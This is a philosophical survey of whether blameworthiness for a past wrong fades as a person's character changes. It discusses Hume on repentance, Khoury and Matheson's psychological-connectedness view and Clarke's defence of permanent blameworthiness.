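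The difficulty is more about culpability than responsibility, which Millican distinguishes in *Hume on free will and moral responsibility*. He reads Hume as holding that a person is responsible for an action when it depended on her choice. Suppose a gunman orders a cashier to open a till with his thumbprint. The cashier is responsible for opening it, since he chose to obey, but he is not culpable, because obeying was right, or at least permissible. The nurse is clearly responsible for moving the bell. But to explain how a responsible action can count for or against someone morally, Millican appeals to choices that reflect an *enduring* feature of her character. The nurse's choice seems not to have reflected one, yet nobody could defend her, as they could the cashier, by saying that she did the right thing.

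Her case also bears on repentance, because by breakfast her spite has gone as completely as the reformed thief's greed. If she is still to blame at breakfast, the disappearance of the bad state that caused an act is not enough to end blame for it. A defender of Hume would then have to find some other difference between her and the thief. Russell, who is generally sympathetic to Hume, thought the tight link between blame and character was one of the weaker parts of Hume's theory.

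### Replies on Hume's behalf

One reply is that the nurse's act was in character after all. Kauppinen illustrates this option with an occasion when he was hurrying for a train at Penn Station with two small children. Someone pushed an elderly woman in a wheelchair into the lift ahead of him, and he swore at them. This may have been unlike him, but a kinder man might have kept his temper even then. If so, the outburst revealed a lasting disposition to swear when he is rushed and tired enough. Similarly, the nurse may always have been disposed to be cruel to a patient who annoyed her on a bad night.

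Sher objects that nearly everyone is disposed to do nearly any kind of bad act under some conceivable conditions. If such dispositions are enough for blame, nearly everyone is to blame for almost everything. Kauppinen answers that people are to blame only for dispositions they reveal in action. The nurse revealed hers, while another nurse with the same weakness may have been lucky enough never to meet the patient who would have provoked her.

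That seems a fair answer to Sher, but it makes reform much harder. The reformed thief no longer wants other people's money in any ordinary situation, but he would probably still take it if he were drunk enough, deep enough in debt and faced with enough cash. If a disposition as narrow as the nurse's can sustain blame, perhaps his can too, and hardly anyone would ever reform completely. A Humean could reply that the thief's old greed was much broader than whatever remains of it, so he is at least far less to blame than he was, but this would not show that his crime has been wiped off.

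Chamberlain's interpretation suggests another reply. Hume wrote that actions make people criminal because they are proofs of "criminal passions *or* principles", and a passion need not last long. Most scholars take Hume's "durable principles of the mind" to be character traits, but Chamberlain argues that a durable principle is a chain of causally connected thoughts and feelings around the time of an action, which may last only a few minutes. In the nurse's case, the chain might run from her irritation at the patient, through her wish to punish him, to a brief satisfaction as she walked away. Such a chain is "durable" only compared with the act of moving a bell, which takes a second. Chamberlain also argues that blame is directed at bad states of mind within these chains, such as her wish to hurt the man, rather than at the chains themselves.

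There is decent evidence that Hume didn't mean lasting traits. When he discusses a wilful murder and looks for the fact that makes it vicious, he lists the murderer's "passions, motives, volitions and thoughts" and doesn't mention any lasting trait. Chamberlain points out that Hume's argument against liberty would be hopeless if he meant traits, because his opponents could say that a short-lived state of mind caused the action. But Hume also says that durable principles "extend over the whole conduct, and enter into the personal character". Chamberlain takes "the whole conduct" to mean the period before and after one action, which is possible but a little strained, and he admits that this is a peculiar use of "durable".

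If Chamberlain is right, Hume can blame the nurse. But the thoughts and feelings behind her act were over by the morning, and those behind each of the five thefts ended just as quickly. Either all of these people stopped being blameworthy within hours, without any repentance, or past states of mind can go on counting against people. Chamberlain takes the second view, and reads Hume as saying that people have moral feelings about what someone's mind includes *or included*. That is sensible, but it gives up the premise that the argument about repentance needed, because if the nurse's spite can still count against her the next morning, the thief's greed can still count against him ten years later.

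Kauppinen's distinction between two kinds of blame allows a more modest reply. The nurse's colleagues have known her for thirty years, and if they are sure that this was an isolated lapse, they may reasonably go on trusting her and wishing her well. Kauppinen says that he would stay on the same terms with a friend who once laughed at his expense, unless the joke revealed something new about the friend's attitude to him. The patient can still resent the nurse, because resentment responds to how she regarded him that night. If Hume was describing only relational blame, his theory gives a plausible result in her case. But then his claim about repentance also applies only to relational blame, and it doesn't imply that the patient or the shop owner should stop feeling resentment.

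### The penitent who relapses

A thief who sincerely repents and then robs another shop a month later raises a question that neither the Treatise nor the Enquiry answers. Perhaps his greed was there all along, and his remorse only suppressed it for a few weeks. In that case, his principles never changed, and anyone who thought he was no longer blameworthy was mistaken. But if his greed went away and then came back, Hume's explanation would clear him of blame for the first theft during the weeks it was gone. Once his greed returns, the first theft again matches something bad in him, so he seems to become blameworthy for it a second time, although he has done nothing more to the first shop owner.

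This is a strange result. People do bring up an old offence when someone reoffends, but usually because they take the new one as a sign that he never changed.

It is hard to say what would make one of these stories true and the other false on Hume's theory of the mind. Chamberlain, following work by Hsueh Qu, argues that a character trait for Hume is nothing more than an interrupted series of similar feelings. A greedy man feels greed on Monday and again on Thursday, and there is no hidden greed on Tuesday to join the two. A month without greed is then only a longer gap. (Qu himself thinks that Hume also needed traits that last while nobody is exercising them, and that his account is therefore incoherent.)

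The best Humean reply is probably that a trait has ended only when the series has stopped for good. On this view, the relapsing thief had not reformed during his honest month, even if he was sincere and felt no greed. This avoids blameworthiness that comes and goes, but it also makes his blameworthiness during that month depend partly on what he would feel later.

### Changing without remorse

Hume's explanation also appears to clear a thief whose greed faded with age and who is indifferent to the theft, if he remembers it at all. Many people would find this hard to accept.

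Hume has a good reply. The thief took the money because he wanted it *and* because he did not care that it was someone else's. If it doesn't bother him that he took £2,000 from a woman who trusted him, he probably still doesn't care much whose property he takes, even though he has lost the desire that led him to take it. Someone who had come to care about other people's property would mind having stolen it, at least when reminded of the theft.

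On this reply, complete reform brings with it a readiness to feel remorse. This explains why people are reluctant to clear an unrepentant man, and it still lets Hume clear someone who has forgotten the theft entirely but would be sorry if he knew. (Whether it matters that someone changed without trying to is another issue.)

Even so, repentance plays no separate role in the reply. A lack of remorse counts against the man only as a sign that he hasn't fully changed. This fits the remark about love and hatred, where repentance helps to produce the change, and the change is what alters observers' feelings.

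Chamberlain describes another way repentance might lessen blame. Remorse, sympathy for the victim and a wish to make amends are pleasing qualities, so observers begin to think of them in place of the old painful ones. In discussing hasty acts, he also suggests that the wrongdoer's later regret makes observers feel some approval, which weakens their disapproval. This draws on Hume's view that opposing passions can destroy each other. Perhaps repentance after a deliberate crime offsets blame in the same way. But courage is also a pleasing quality, and nobody thinks a thief's courage cancels the blame for his theft.

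Hume's explanation leaves out the victim. Kauppinen quotes Adam Smith's view that resentment aims chiefly at making the offender feel what he did and repent of it. If Smith was right, remorse satisfies resentment in a way that courage, or a gradual loss of greed, does not. Kauppinen gives the example of a husband who has had a brief affair. He is deeply sorry, and his wife gradually stops resenting him, but she still doesn't trust him or enjoy his company as she used to. Her trust and enjoyment return only much later, if at all. Presumably his remorse helped ease her resentment, while his years of faithfulness restored her trust.

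To the extent that people accept Hume's observation that repentance wipes off every crime, they may do so because remorse makes resentment seem out of place, not because the crime is no longer evidence of the person's character. Hume inferred his principle from the observation without ruling out this explanation. It is a further question whether remorse reduces blameworthiness or only makes it kinder to stop resenting someone.

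### Whether reform is an excuse

In *Do Repentance and Change of Character Excuse Wrongdoing?*, Frimpong-Mansoh (2012) uses Hume's account to defend a stronger conclusion. He notes that Hume never said clearly whether people are morally obliged to excuse a wrongdoer who has repented and changed, and argues that justice and fairness require it. He considers forgiveness optional, however, because it is a sentiment of mercy and compassion.

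"Excuse" is not the best word for the effect of repentance, although in one ordinary sense to excuse someone is just to release him from something, as a judge may excuse a juror from service. An excuse for a wrong has to date from the time of the act, so a change of heart ten years later comes too late. It would also be odd for a penitent to offer his repentance as an excuse, since repenting involves accepting that he did wrong, and remorse would be out of place if he had been blameless all along. The confusion is understandable, because Hume discussed repentance alongside ignorance and haste.

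Frimpong-Mansoh's main point doesn't depend on the word. If a reformed wrongdoer no longer merits blame, then people who stop blaming him are treating him as he deserves rather than doing him a favour, and he could complain if they kept blaming him. This differs from forgiveness, which presupposes that there is still something to forgive. His claim also concerns people who have both repented and changed, so it doesn't depend on what Hume should say about those who have done only one.

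But Hume's argument supports only part of this obligation. If the shop owner knows that the thief has become honest and still tells other employers not to trust him, she misrepresents him, and he has a fair complaint against her. If she only keeps privately resenting what he did, Hume has not shown that she is mistaken about him, so it is much less clear that she is treating him unjustly.

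## The view that blameworthiness fades as character changes

Khoury and Matheson reach much the same conclusion as Hume without claiming that an act counts against someone only as evidence of character. They argue that a thief does not stay blameworthy for life, however he changes, just because he is still the person who committed the theft. Being the same person, in their view, requires much less than people tend to suppose, and a killer can be the same person as the saint he becomes even if the two have nothing distinctive in common.

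### What it takes to be the same person

In one of Khoury and Matheson's examples, Barry robs a liquor store and kills the owner, then persuades the detectives that the man in their video is his twin brother, Larry. Larry gets the blame that Barry deserves. This is plainly wrong, because Barry is identical with the robber and Larry isn't. The example might suggest that whoever is identical with a wrongdoer stays exactly as blameworthy as the wrongdoer was. Khoury and Matheson think this is the most plausible way to understand the permanence view. On this reading, being the same person is enough to keep someone blameworthy once he is, but it doesn't make him blameworthy in the first place, since then everybody would be.

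"Identical" here means *numerically* identical, a relation that a thing has only to itself. Two new cars of the same model and colour may be exactly alike, but they are two cars. A white car that someone paints black is still the same car. Numerical identity does not come in degrees. It is also *transitive*, so if a boy is identical with a certain young man, and that young man with a certain pensioner, then the boy and the pensioner are the same person. If identity is what keeps people blameworthy, someone might therefore think that blameworthiness never fades.

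Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. On the biological account, a person is an organism and exists for as long as its vital functions continue. A person could therefore survive in a persistent vegetative state with no mental life, and so could also survive the loss of their character.

The psychological account looks more promising for the permanence view, because it ties identity to the mind. In the version that Derek Parfit developed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), it uses three relations:

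- *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links between particular mental states at different times. A memory has such a link to the experience that caused it, and so does a desire to the same desire a year later. Connectedness comes in degrees, because more or fewer of these links can hold.
- *Strong connectedness* holds when there are enough direct links. Parfit thought that half the number that hold over any ordinary day would be enough.
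- *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

Of these relations, only continuity can be what identity consists in, because identity is transitive and strong connectedness isn't. A woman of forty is strongly connected to herself yesterday, and she was strongly connected yesterday to herself the day before. She has few direct links, if any, to herself at two, but she is the same person. Continuity gives the right result because a chain of strong connections links her to herself at two.

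The drawback is that a chain of overlapping mental states can be unbroken even if no single state lasts from beginning to end. Suppose a man has a hundred distinctive mental states, the kind that vary from person to person, and replaces one of them every month. Each month, 99 of the hundred survive. After eight years and four months, none of the original hundred is left, but he is still psychologically continuous with the man he was. Khoury (2022), in *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness*, points out that repairing Parfit's version wouldn't remove this result, because any account that keeps identity transitive while people change will have it too.

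### Brian and Leon

Khoury and Matheson use two cases to argue that identity isn't enough to keep a person blameworthy. In one, Brian does something blameworthy and later suffers severe brain damage in a car accident. He is still biologically and psychologically continuous with the man he was, so if identity is enough, he is as blameworthy as ever, even if he now has the mental capacities of a two-year-old. They find this confused, because they think a person can be blameworthy at a given time only if he is a moral agent at that time, capable of acting in ways he could be responsible for.

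Brian's case doesn't weaken the permanence view much. A defender could add the condition that the person must still be a moral agent, and the reformed thief would remain as blameworthy as on the day of the theft.

Leon is a harder case. At thirty, he is a ruthless conquistador searching for the elixir of life. He finds an island where people drink from an ancient well and often live beyond 500. Their characters change as other people's do, but over such long lives the changes can leave nothing of the earlier character. Leon drinks from the well and massacres the island's native inhabitants, meeting every condition for blame. At 530, after many gradual changes, he is psychologically identical to whichever moral saint the reader most admires. He doesn't remember the massacre, and he no longer has any of the beliefs, desires or intentions that led to it.

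Leon has remained biologically and psychologically continuous with the man who carried out the massacre, so he is the same person on either account of identity. Khoury and Matheson find it intuitively compelling that he is no longer blameworthy for it. If they are right, being the same person who committed a wrong isn't enough to remain blameworthy for it.

They admit that the case is outlandish, but they wanted one where the change was complete because the permanence view is a claim about every possible change. A more serious worry is that Leon's crime was a massacre. People who think that blameworthiness for an atrocity never ends may still consider him blameworthy. The case might persuade more people if he had stolen a purse, but then it would be hard to tell whether they were responding to the change in him or to how minor the offence was.

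Someone could also defend the permanence view by denying that the saint is Leon. Khoury and Matheson reply with a dilemma. They imagine Leon's psychology changing at a constant rate, one connection at a time. If he stops existing at a definite moment, the loss of a single connection separates a man who is fully blameworthy for a massacre from one who isn't blameworthy at all. That is strange, and any choice of moment looks arbitrary. If he fades out gradually instead, the relation that fades isn't numerical identity, because identity doesn't come in degrees.

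### The flaw that Leon lacks

Khoury and Matheson also explain *why* Leon has stopped being blameworthy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To blame someone is, at least in part, to represent him as having a flaw.
2. Blame is fitting only if this representation is accurate.
3. At 530, Leon has no flaw.
4. So it isn't fitting to blame him.

The argument is meant to apply even if blame is only a private judgment or a feeling of resentment. It is therefore a reply to the suggestion that Leon is still blameworthy but that, all things considered, nobody should blame him. If blaming Leon involves representing him as flawed, the blame is inaccurate regardless of its consequences.

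The first premise is the difficulty. An islander who resents Leon might be representing him as a man who *is* ruthless, or as one who *was* ruthless when he acted. The argument needs the first reading, and Hume's argument had a similar gap. Khoury defends that reading partly by introspection, since he thinks resenting someone feels like seeing a defect in him. He adds that nobody could demand that a moral exemplar improve. That is true, but resentment might contain a different demand, such as that Leon acknowledge what he did, which even a moral exemplar could still have to do.

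Matheson later made the point by asking whether an act still "speaks for" the person. He argues that we can note a blemish in someone's history without holding it against him, and that blame stings because it concerns what he is like now. Clarke rejects this account of blame, and his criticisms are the main defence of the permanence view.

The flaw also has to be of the right kind. If Leon had become gentle but vain, his vanity would hardly make him blameworthy for the massacre. Now suppose that he had been gentle for two centuries and then became ruthless again for unrelated reasons. Blaming him for the massacre would correctly represent him as having a flaw of the right kind. But his new ruthlessness would not be connected with the old, because a direct connection requires the earlier state to cause the later one in the right way.

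Khoury and Matheson's positive view depends on connectedness, so it presumably implies that the new ruthlessness would not make Leon blameworthy for the massacre again. This seems better than the result Hume's explanation gave for the thief who reforms and relapses. But it is often hard to say whether an old desire has come back or a similar new one has appeared, and the phrase "in the right way" does not settle which has happened.

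### What Leon might still owe his victims

The islanders live a long time, so a survivor of the massacre might still be alive to meet Leon at 530. It may seem that she could properly blame him, and that he ought to apologise, feel guilty and pay compensation. Khoury and Matheson answer that each of these responses could be appropriate in some way even if he is not blameworthy.

They compare the survivor to someone who has overwhelming but misleading evidence that her friend has spread a vicious rumour about her. Her blame is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the friend, who did nothing. In the real world, people usually keep many of their traits, so the fact that Leon is the man who carried out the massacre is some evidence that he is still blameworthy for it, and the survivor can reasonably blame him on that basis.

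Khoury and Matheson's answer about apology follows from this. The friend may owe it to the angry woman to explain himself, admit that her suspicion was reasonable, and say he is sorry about the harm. Leon may have similar reasons if he knows how he appears to the survivor. They leave open whether this would count as a genuine apology.

They discuss guilt using Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Daniel Jacobson argues that the driver's guilt can be irrational but still admirable, because a good person in his position would search his conduct for something to blame himself for. If Leon knew about his past, he might similarly search his character for traces of the conquistador and feel guilty because he believed some must remain. But in the case they describe, he has no grounds for such a search, because his mind exactly matches the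 saint's, and the saint doesn't believe that he was ever a conquistador.

Leon's duty to compensate his victims could come from having benefited from the massacre, much as people who have benefited from slavery may owe something to its victims' descendants.

These answers succeed against the view that apology or compensation *proves* blameworthiness. They are less convincing if the survivor knows everything about the change in Leon and resents him anyway. She isn't relying on misleading evidence, so Khoury and Matheson have to say that her resentment no longer fits him, and that claim depends on the argument about the flaw. Their account of compensation also seems to make Leon's debt depend on what he gained. If the massacre brought him nothing, they would need another reason why he owes the survivor anything.

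### How much blame is left

Khoury and Matheson conclude that a person's later blameworthiness for an act is a function of relevant psychological connectedness. He is as blameworthy as when he acted if all the relevant connections survive, less blameworthy if only some survive, and not blameworthy at all if none do.

Parfit had suggested something similar about punishment. In a passage Ramsoomair quotes, Parfit imagines a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. Parfit thinks that a convict deserves less punishment when he is less closely connected to himself at the time of his crime, and that this man may now deserve none.

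Khoury and Matheson deliberately don't specify how blameworthiness diminishes as a person's psychological connections to their past self are lost. It need not fall at a steady rate, since a man might keep the same outlook for years and then lose most of it in a moral epiphany. It also need not fall in proportion to the connections lost.

Even so, a proportional rule usefully illustrates how much depends on *which* connections count. Suppose a thief was blameworthy to degree 8 out of 10 when he stole. He had forty distinctive mental states, and four of them moved him to steal: he wanted the money, didn't care whose it was, despised his employer and enjoyed getting away with things. Ten years later he still wants money, but he has lost four of the forty states, including the other three that moved him to steal.

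- If his whole psychology counts, 36 of his 40 states survive, or 90%. His blameworthiness is 8 × 0.9 = 7.2.
- If only the states behind the theft count, one of the four survives, or 25%. His blameworthiness is 8 × 0.25 = 2.

The thief has kept his friends, his politics and his taste in music, but it is hard to see why these should keep him blameworthy for a theft. The opposite case is at least as strong an objection. Suppose he had lost the other 36 psychological states and kept the four that moved him to steal. If his whole psychology counted, his blameworthiness would fall to 0.8, although he would be just as ready to steal as before.

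In *Synchronic and Diachronic Responsibility*, Khoury (2013) argues that a person's later blameworthiness depends on how far they retain the psychological states behind the act. ("Synchronic" responsibility is responsibility at the time of the act, and "diachronic" responsibility is responsibility for it later.) If Jack was rude to Jill because he was a self-absorbed narcissist, he remains blameworthy to the extent that he is still one. Whether he has since lost his interest in politics makes no difference. Khoury and Matheson mention this proposal in their joint article without adopting it, and leave open whether a person's whole psychology counts or some part of it has special weight.

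In his 2022 article, Khoury sensibly narrows the relevant states to the criticisable ones that the act expressed. If a man steals to buy his mother a present, his love for her is one of the states behind the theft, but he doesn't have to stop loving her to become less blameworthy.

The numbers in the illustration are less exact than they look because they depend on how we count motives. If we divide the thief's wish for money into a wish for clothes and a wish for holidays, two of five motives survive instead of one of four. Some motives also matter more than others. A thief who stops despising his employer but still doesn't care about other people's property has probably not changed in the way that matters most.

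A simple count also can't show whether blameworthiness could increase, which Khoury's 2013 proposal allows. Suppose Jane insults her brother half-heartedly, feeling bad about it even as she enjoys it. Years later, she has lost her misgivings and only wishes she had said something crueller. Khoury thinks she is now more blameworthy for the insult than she was then. So the direction of a change has to matter, as well as how much of the old state survives.

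Khoury and Matheson deny that their view lets wrongdoers off lightly. On their view, a few good deeds after an atrocity wouldn't make anyone less blameworthy, because such deeds are only evidence of psychological change. Only changes in a person's beliefs, desires and concerns can reduce blameworthiness, and people can't make these changes simply by deciding to.

Khoury also cites research in which people's judgments of how much punishment and criticism a past wrong deserves varied with how connected they thought the wrongdoer was to his earlier self. This suggests that the view matches the way many people think, although they may have been judging whether to keep blaming him rather than whether he is still blameworthy.

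### Responsibility without identity

Khoury and Matheson set aside the question of whether, if a person can cease to be blameworthy for an act, a different person could be blameworthy for it. David Shoemaker takes up this question in "Responsibility without Identity" (2012), where he argues against the common view that only the same person who did wrong can be responsible for the act.

The common view is appealing because people are responsible only for their own actions, and an action seems to be someone's own only if he is the person who did it. This argument looks weaker in the case of *fission*, a standard thought experiment about identity. Suppose that the two halves of a criminal's brain are transplanted into two bodies, and that both of the resulting people have his memories, beliefs and character. They can't both be identical with him, because they are two people, and there is no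 reason to identify him with one rather than the other. The argument then implies that neither is responsible for his crimes, but it would be odd if he could escape all blame by arranging to be divided.

Khoury's 2013 proposal handles this case easily, because both people are fully connected to the states behind the crime. It doesn't make a stranger blameworthy just because he is equally greedy, since his greed didn't come from the criminal's. But it means two people can each be fully blameworthy for a crime one man committed alone, which some will find nearly as odd.

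In *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, Sebo (2015) goes further in separating responsibility from identity. He argues that even if people are not the same agents over time, they can still be complicit in, criticisable for or liable for what they did in the past. He models this on the responsibility one person can have for what another does. A person might therefore be criticisable for one past act and only liable for another, so whether they are still responsible may not have a single answer.

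### When a changed person can still answer for an act

Ramsoomair asks a related question about *answerability*, an idea she takes from the philosopher Angela Smith. A person is answerable for something when it makes sense to ask him to justify it, because it depends on his judgments about what matters. A man isn't answerable for being tall, but his partner can ask him to justify forgetting her birthday, even though he didn't choose to forget, since he would probably have remembered if he had cared more.

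Ramsoomair argues that a person can answer for a past act only from the outlook he has now. If he has lost everything in his outlook that led him to act, he can still explain what happened, but he can no longer speak for the reasons he had.

Ramsoomair develops this through Alex, the violent teenager in *A Clockwork Orange*, who goes to prison for murder. Prison officials condition him to feel sick at the thought of violence. In the film, his desires survive the conditioning, and he returns to his violent fantasies once it is reversed. In the original British edition of the novel, he later starts to tire of crime and to want a family. Ramsoomair adds a version in which technicians replace all his values with new ones.

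She calls the change in the last version *replacement* and the changes in the film and the novel *alteration*. Tomato soup with extra basil is still tomato soup, but a cook who keeps swapping out the ingredients eventually makes something else. In the film and at the end of the novel, Alex still has enough of his old outlook to be answerable, but he wouldn't be after a complete replacement.

The soup comparison also shows the problem with her distinction, because someone might replace his ingredients one at a time. Ramsoomair draws here on Delia Graff's work on vague words such as "bald". Graff observed that two things can differ slightly and still be the same for present purposes, as two scoops of coffee are when someone just wants a cup of coffee. Ramsoomair proposes that a person remains answerable for an act as long as he is "saliently similar" to his earlier self. The similarity must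 be relevant to the act, so a belief in animal rights matters if he once broke animals out of a laboratory but not if he embezzled money.

Her view is close to Khoury's in this respect. But she thinks the degree of similarity required depends partly on the circumstances and on why people are asking. She suggests that a serious crime calls for more care over this than a forgotten birthday. It seems to follow that two people with different purposes could reach different verdicts about the same man without either being mistaken. Khoury and Matheson, by contrast, treat blameworthiness as a property a person has regardless of anyone else's purposes.

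Ramsoomair applies her account to Stanley Williams, a founder of the Crips street gang, whom California executed in 2005 for murders he committed in 1979. In prison he denounced gang violence, wrote children's books warning against it, and was nominated for the Nobel Peace Prize. He also refused to inform on former associates, which he regarded as snitching. Ramsoomair thinks he had probably altered without being replaced, so he was still answerable for the murders. She adds that being answerable would not by itself justify punishing him, let alone killing him.

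Ramsoomair holds that even fiercely repudiating the past doesn't end answerability. A person who is ashamed of his old impulses may still have them, and his shame may only be a sign that they will fade. Khoury writes that genuine repentance consists in breaking the connections to the earlier act, so it always makes a person less blameworthy. Both claims can hold for the tempted thief, who has broken only some of these connections because he now cares whose money he takes but still wants it.

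### How the view differs from Hume's

Hume would agree with Khoury and Matheson that a change in the motives behind a person's conduct is enough to reduce blameworthiness, but a change in outward conduct alone isn't. They also agree that these motives can change without repentance. Khoury states outright that repentance is sufficient to reduce blameworthiness but not necessary.

Khoury and Matheson differ from Hume mainly in allowing separate accounts of how people become blameworthy and how they stop being blameworthy. Hume used one principle to explain both, which made it hard to blame the kind nurse who moved her patient's call bell out of reach in a moment of spite. On Khoury and Matheson's view, she could become blameworthy because of what she knew and wanted that night, whether or not it was typical of her.

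But the view has trouble with the next morning, when her spite has gone. Khoury considers a similar worry about a fickle person who wakes up without the mental states behind yesterday's wrong. He replies that the relevant states are deep ones, such as a person's values and concerns. They are bound up with so many other beliefs, feelings and habits that they rarely disappear overnight. (Whether a pill that removed them would also remove blameworthiness is a separate problem.)

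This reply works for most deliberate wrongs, including the five thefts. It works for the nurse only if her spite expressed a lasting trait, such as a lack of concern for patients who annoy her. If her spite was just a passing state, the view implies that she is no longer blameworthy by breakfast, when her patient has only just got his call bell back.

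## The view that blameworthiness is permanent

On the permanence view, the nurse who moved her patient's call bell during the night is just as blameworthy at breakfast, and will be in thirty years. Whether her spite was a passing mood or a settled trait doesn't matter, because nothing about a person's later character affects how blameworthy she is. The view covers every wrong, however small. Fazeli, who rejects it under the name "the Hardliner's Claim", points out that it applies to a pupil who cheated on a school test as well as to a mass murderer. Both stay blameworthy forever, though to very different degrees.

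Fazeli lists defenders of the view going back to 1970. Much of the recent debate concerns Clarke's defence in *Still Guilty* (2022), which gives a short argument for permanence and a much longer set of replies to critics.

### From guilt to blameworthiness

Clarke's argument is about *being* guilty of an offence, which is different from feeling guilty about it. It runs as follows:

1. Anyone who is guilty of a moral offence remains guilty of it forever.
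2. Anyone who is guilty of an offence is culpable for it.
3. Anyone who is culpable for an offence is to blame for it.
4. To be to blame for something is to be worthy of blame for it.
5. So anyone who is once blameworthy for an offence is blameworthy for it forever.

(The conclusion also needs the assumption that only the guilty are blameworthy, which seems safe.)

Clarke argues that guilt lasts forever by comparing moral guilt with criminal guilt. A burglar becomes guilty of burglary when he breaks in, not when a jury convicts him. If he serves his sentence or receives a pardon, he may owe society nothing more, but he is still guilty of the burglary. Clarke thinks that people who atone for a moral offence likewise remain guilty of it. A man might say that he used to cheat on his taxes but is "no longer guilty of that", but he would only mean that he has stopped cheating.

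Matheson objects that "guilty", "culpable", "to blame" and "blameworthy" all mean the same thing, so the argument just restates its conclusion. He also thinks it fails to distinguish becoming blameworthy from remaining blameworthy.

In his 2025 reply, Clarke points out that Matheson quoted the argument without its opening claim, that guilt lasts forever. The other premises only connect guilt with blameworthiness, so they can't show that either lasts. If Matheson is right that the words all mean the same thing, then the complete argument is valid, and Matheson has to say that people can stop being guilty of things they did. Clarke thinks they can't. He thinks "I was guilty of that offence, but now I am innocent of it" sounds wrong because it could never be true.

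The sentence does sound wrong, but *Debt and Desert* (Carlsson 2024) raises an objection that doesn't depend on accepting it. If "guilty" just means "blameworthy", the claim that guilt lasts forever assumes what Clarke set out to prove. If "guilty" instead means that the person did wrong with enough knowledge and control, guilt does last forever, because the past is fixed, but it doesn't follow that blame fits the person now.

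Ordinary English gives Carlsson some support. It would be odd to say that the reformed thief is no longer guilty of the theft, and nearly as odd to say that he is no longer to blame for it, as if someone else had done it. But it isn't odd to say that he no longer deserves blame for it. This suggests that Clarke's argument goes wrong in moving from being to blame to being worthy of blame. Clarke could reply that "he no longer deserves blame" is just a loose way of saying that people should stop blaming him. He would then need to explain how people can have good reason to stop blaming someone who is as blameworthy as ever.

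Matheson finds the same gap in two other arguments for permanence. King argues that a person is blameworthy because he met certain conditions when he acted, and it will always be true that he met them. Howard argues that if someone has wronged you without excuse, nothing can change that fact, so it is always a reason to resent him. Both assume, as Clarke does, that whatever made someone blameworthy is enough to keep him blameworthy.

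### More than a mark on a record

Some philosophers picture each person as having a moral ledger. On Zimmerman's version, someone is blameworthy if it would be correct to judge that his ledger contains a debit. If blame were nothing more than this judgment, blameworthiness would be permanent, as long as nobody can erase the entries. A theft of £2,000 would still be in the thief's ledger fifty years later.

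Clarke doesn't rest his case for permanence on the idea of a moral ledger, because a person can read an entry in a ledger without holding the offence against anyone, and so without blaming anyone in his sense. The view that blame is a kind of grading faces a similar objection, since a person can grade someone calmly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on blame, Scanlon argued that grading lacks blame's characteristic force.

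Clarke's thesis therefore has the surprising consequence that someone could still hold the theft against the reformed thief when he is ninety without misjudging him. Matheson also understands blame as holding something against a person, so he and Clarke are arguing about the same thing. But Matheson compares the moral record to a story with chapters rather than a single ledger. In each new chapter, it is an open question whether the person is still as blameworthy as he was in the last.

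Clarke's claim is also weaker than it may seem. He says that a person is blameworthy as long as *some possible* blame of him, by *someone*, would be fitting, even if nobody is actually in a position to blame him.

### When people should stop blaming

Clarke agrees that blame should often weaken or end. He just doesn't think that this makes the wrongdoer any less blameworthy.

Sometimes blame should weaken because it has lasted a long time. Clarke accepts that Megan's anger at her neighbour should have faded after thirty years, and he compares her anger with grief. A death may be as great a loss ten years later, but most people think it reasonable to grieve less by then. One explanation is that milder grief is reasonable even though it no longer fits the size of the loss. Another is that how much grief is fitting depends partly on how long the person has been grieving.

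Philosophers often say that a fitting emotion must have the right *shape* and the right *size*. Blame of an innocent man has the wrong shape, because he lacks the property that blame attributes to him. Fury over a borrowed pencil has the wrong size. If duration also matters, then ten years of resentment could make further strong resentment unfitting for the shop owner, without any change in the thief or in how bad the theft was.

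Matheson doubts this. A widower who has been through a long period of grief may come across a photograph of his wife and briefly grieve as intensely as he did at first. Defenders of the duration view must say that the photograph somehow makes his old grief fitting again.

What the wrongdoer has done since may also give people reason to blame her less. Clarke says that genuine remorse can soften people's hearts and give them hope that she will behave better. When victims have fully forgiven her, outsiders may follow their example and stop holding the offence against her. Clarke sees "a meanness of spirit" in people who go on blaming her as much as before. But meanness is a fault in how they treat her, and they may still be right about what she deserves, just as a joke can be no less funny at a funeral, where nobody should laugh at it.

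### The redeemed wrongdoer

Matheson's main example, which he calls Redeemed Wrongdoer, is a thief who has reformed, made full amends and won her victim's forgiveness. Hardly anyone thinks people should keep blaming her as they did at first. Matheson says this is because she has become less blameworthy, while Clarke says it is because continuing to blame her would be mean. Since both explanations fit this reaction, the example doesn't refute permanence by itself. Matheson recognises this and calls it the most powerful objection to his own side.

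Matheson returns to the example of the bear and supposes that it has lost its limbs and sharp teeth. Someone who remembers how dangerous it was might feel afraid of it *as it used to be*, but it no longer makes sense to fear it as it is now. So an attitude can stop fitting something because that thing has changed. Matheson thinks anyone who believes blameworthiness is permanent needs to explain why blame is different.

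One explanation is that people fear a bear for what it might do, which depends on its teeth, but blame a thief for what he did. The bear example shows that some attitudes stop fitting when their objects change, but not that blame is one of them.

Clarke accepts that an admirable person can stop being admirable, because people who admire someone are usually assessing her overall, or overall in some role. An orator, for example, may stop being admirable when she loses her gift. But blame is a response to a person for a particular act, omission or outcome, and her later life doesn't change what she did.

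The contrast seems right as far as it goes. Suppose a woman pulled a child out of a river at twenty and became a swindler at fifty. She may no longer be admirable, but she still deserves credit for the rescue. Khoury and Matheson believe that praiseworthiness can also end, so they would presumably have to say that her credit fades as she loses the courage and concern behind the rescue. That is harder to accept than the parallel claim about the thief.

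However, if people who blame a thief also treat the theft as a sign of something still wrong with him, as Hume thought, then his later life could make their blame inaccurate without changing anything about the theft.

### Flawed people and flawed histories

Khoury and Matheson argue that blame attributes a flaw to someone, and that Leon, the conquistador who became a saint, no longer has one. In *Still Guilty*, Clarke answers that Leon has committed mass murder, which is "a pretty big flaw". On Clarke's view, Leon acquired this flaw on the day of the massacre and still has it 500 years later, even though he has forgotten what he did.

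A "flaw" here can be something in a person's history or something wrong with him now. If a car has been perfectly repaired after a serious crash, a buyer might still want to know about the crash, but a mechanic who examined the car today would find nothing wrong. Clarke thinks a flaw in someone's history is enough to make blame fitting. Matheson thinks blame is more like the mechanic's report, and that it misrepresents someone who has nothing wrong with him now.

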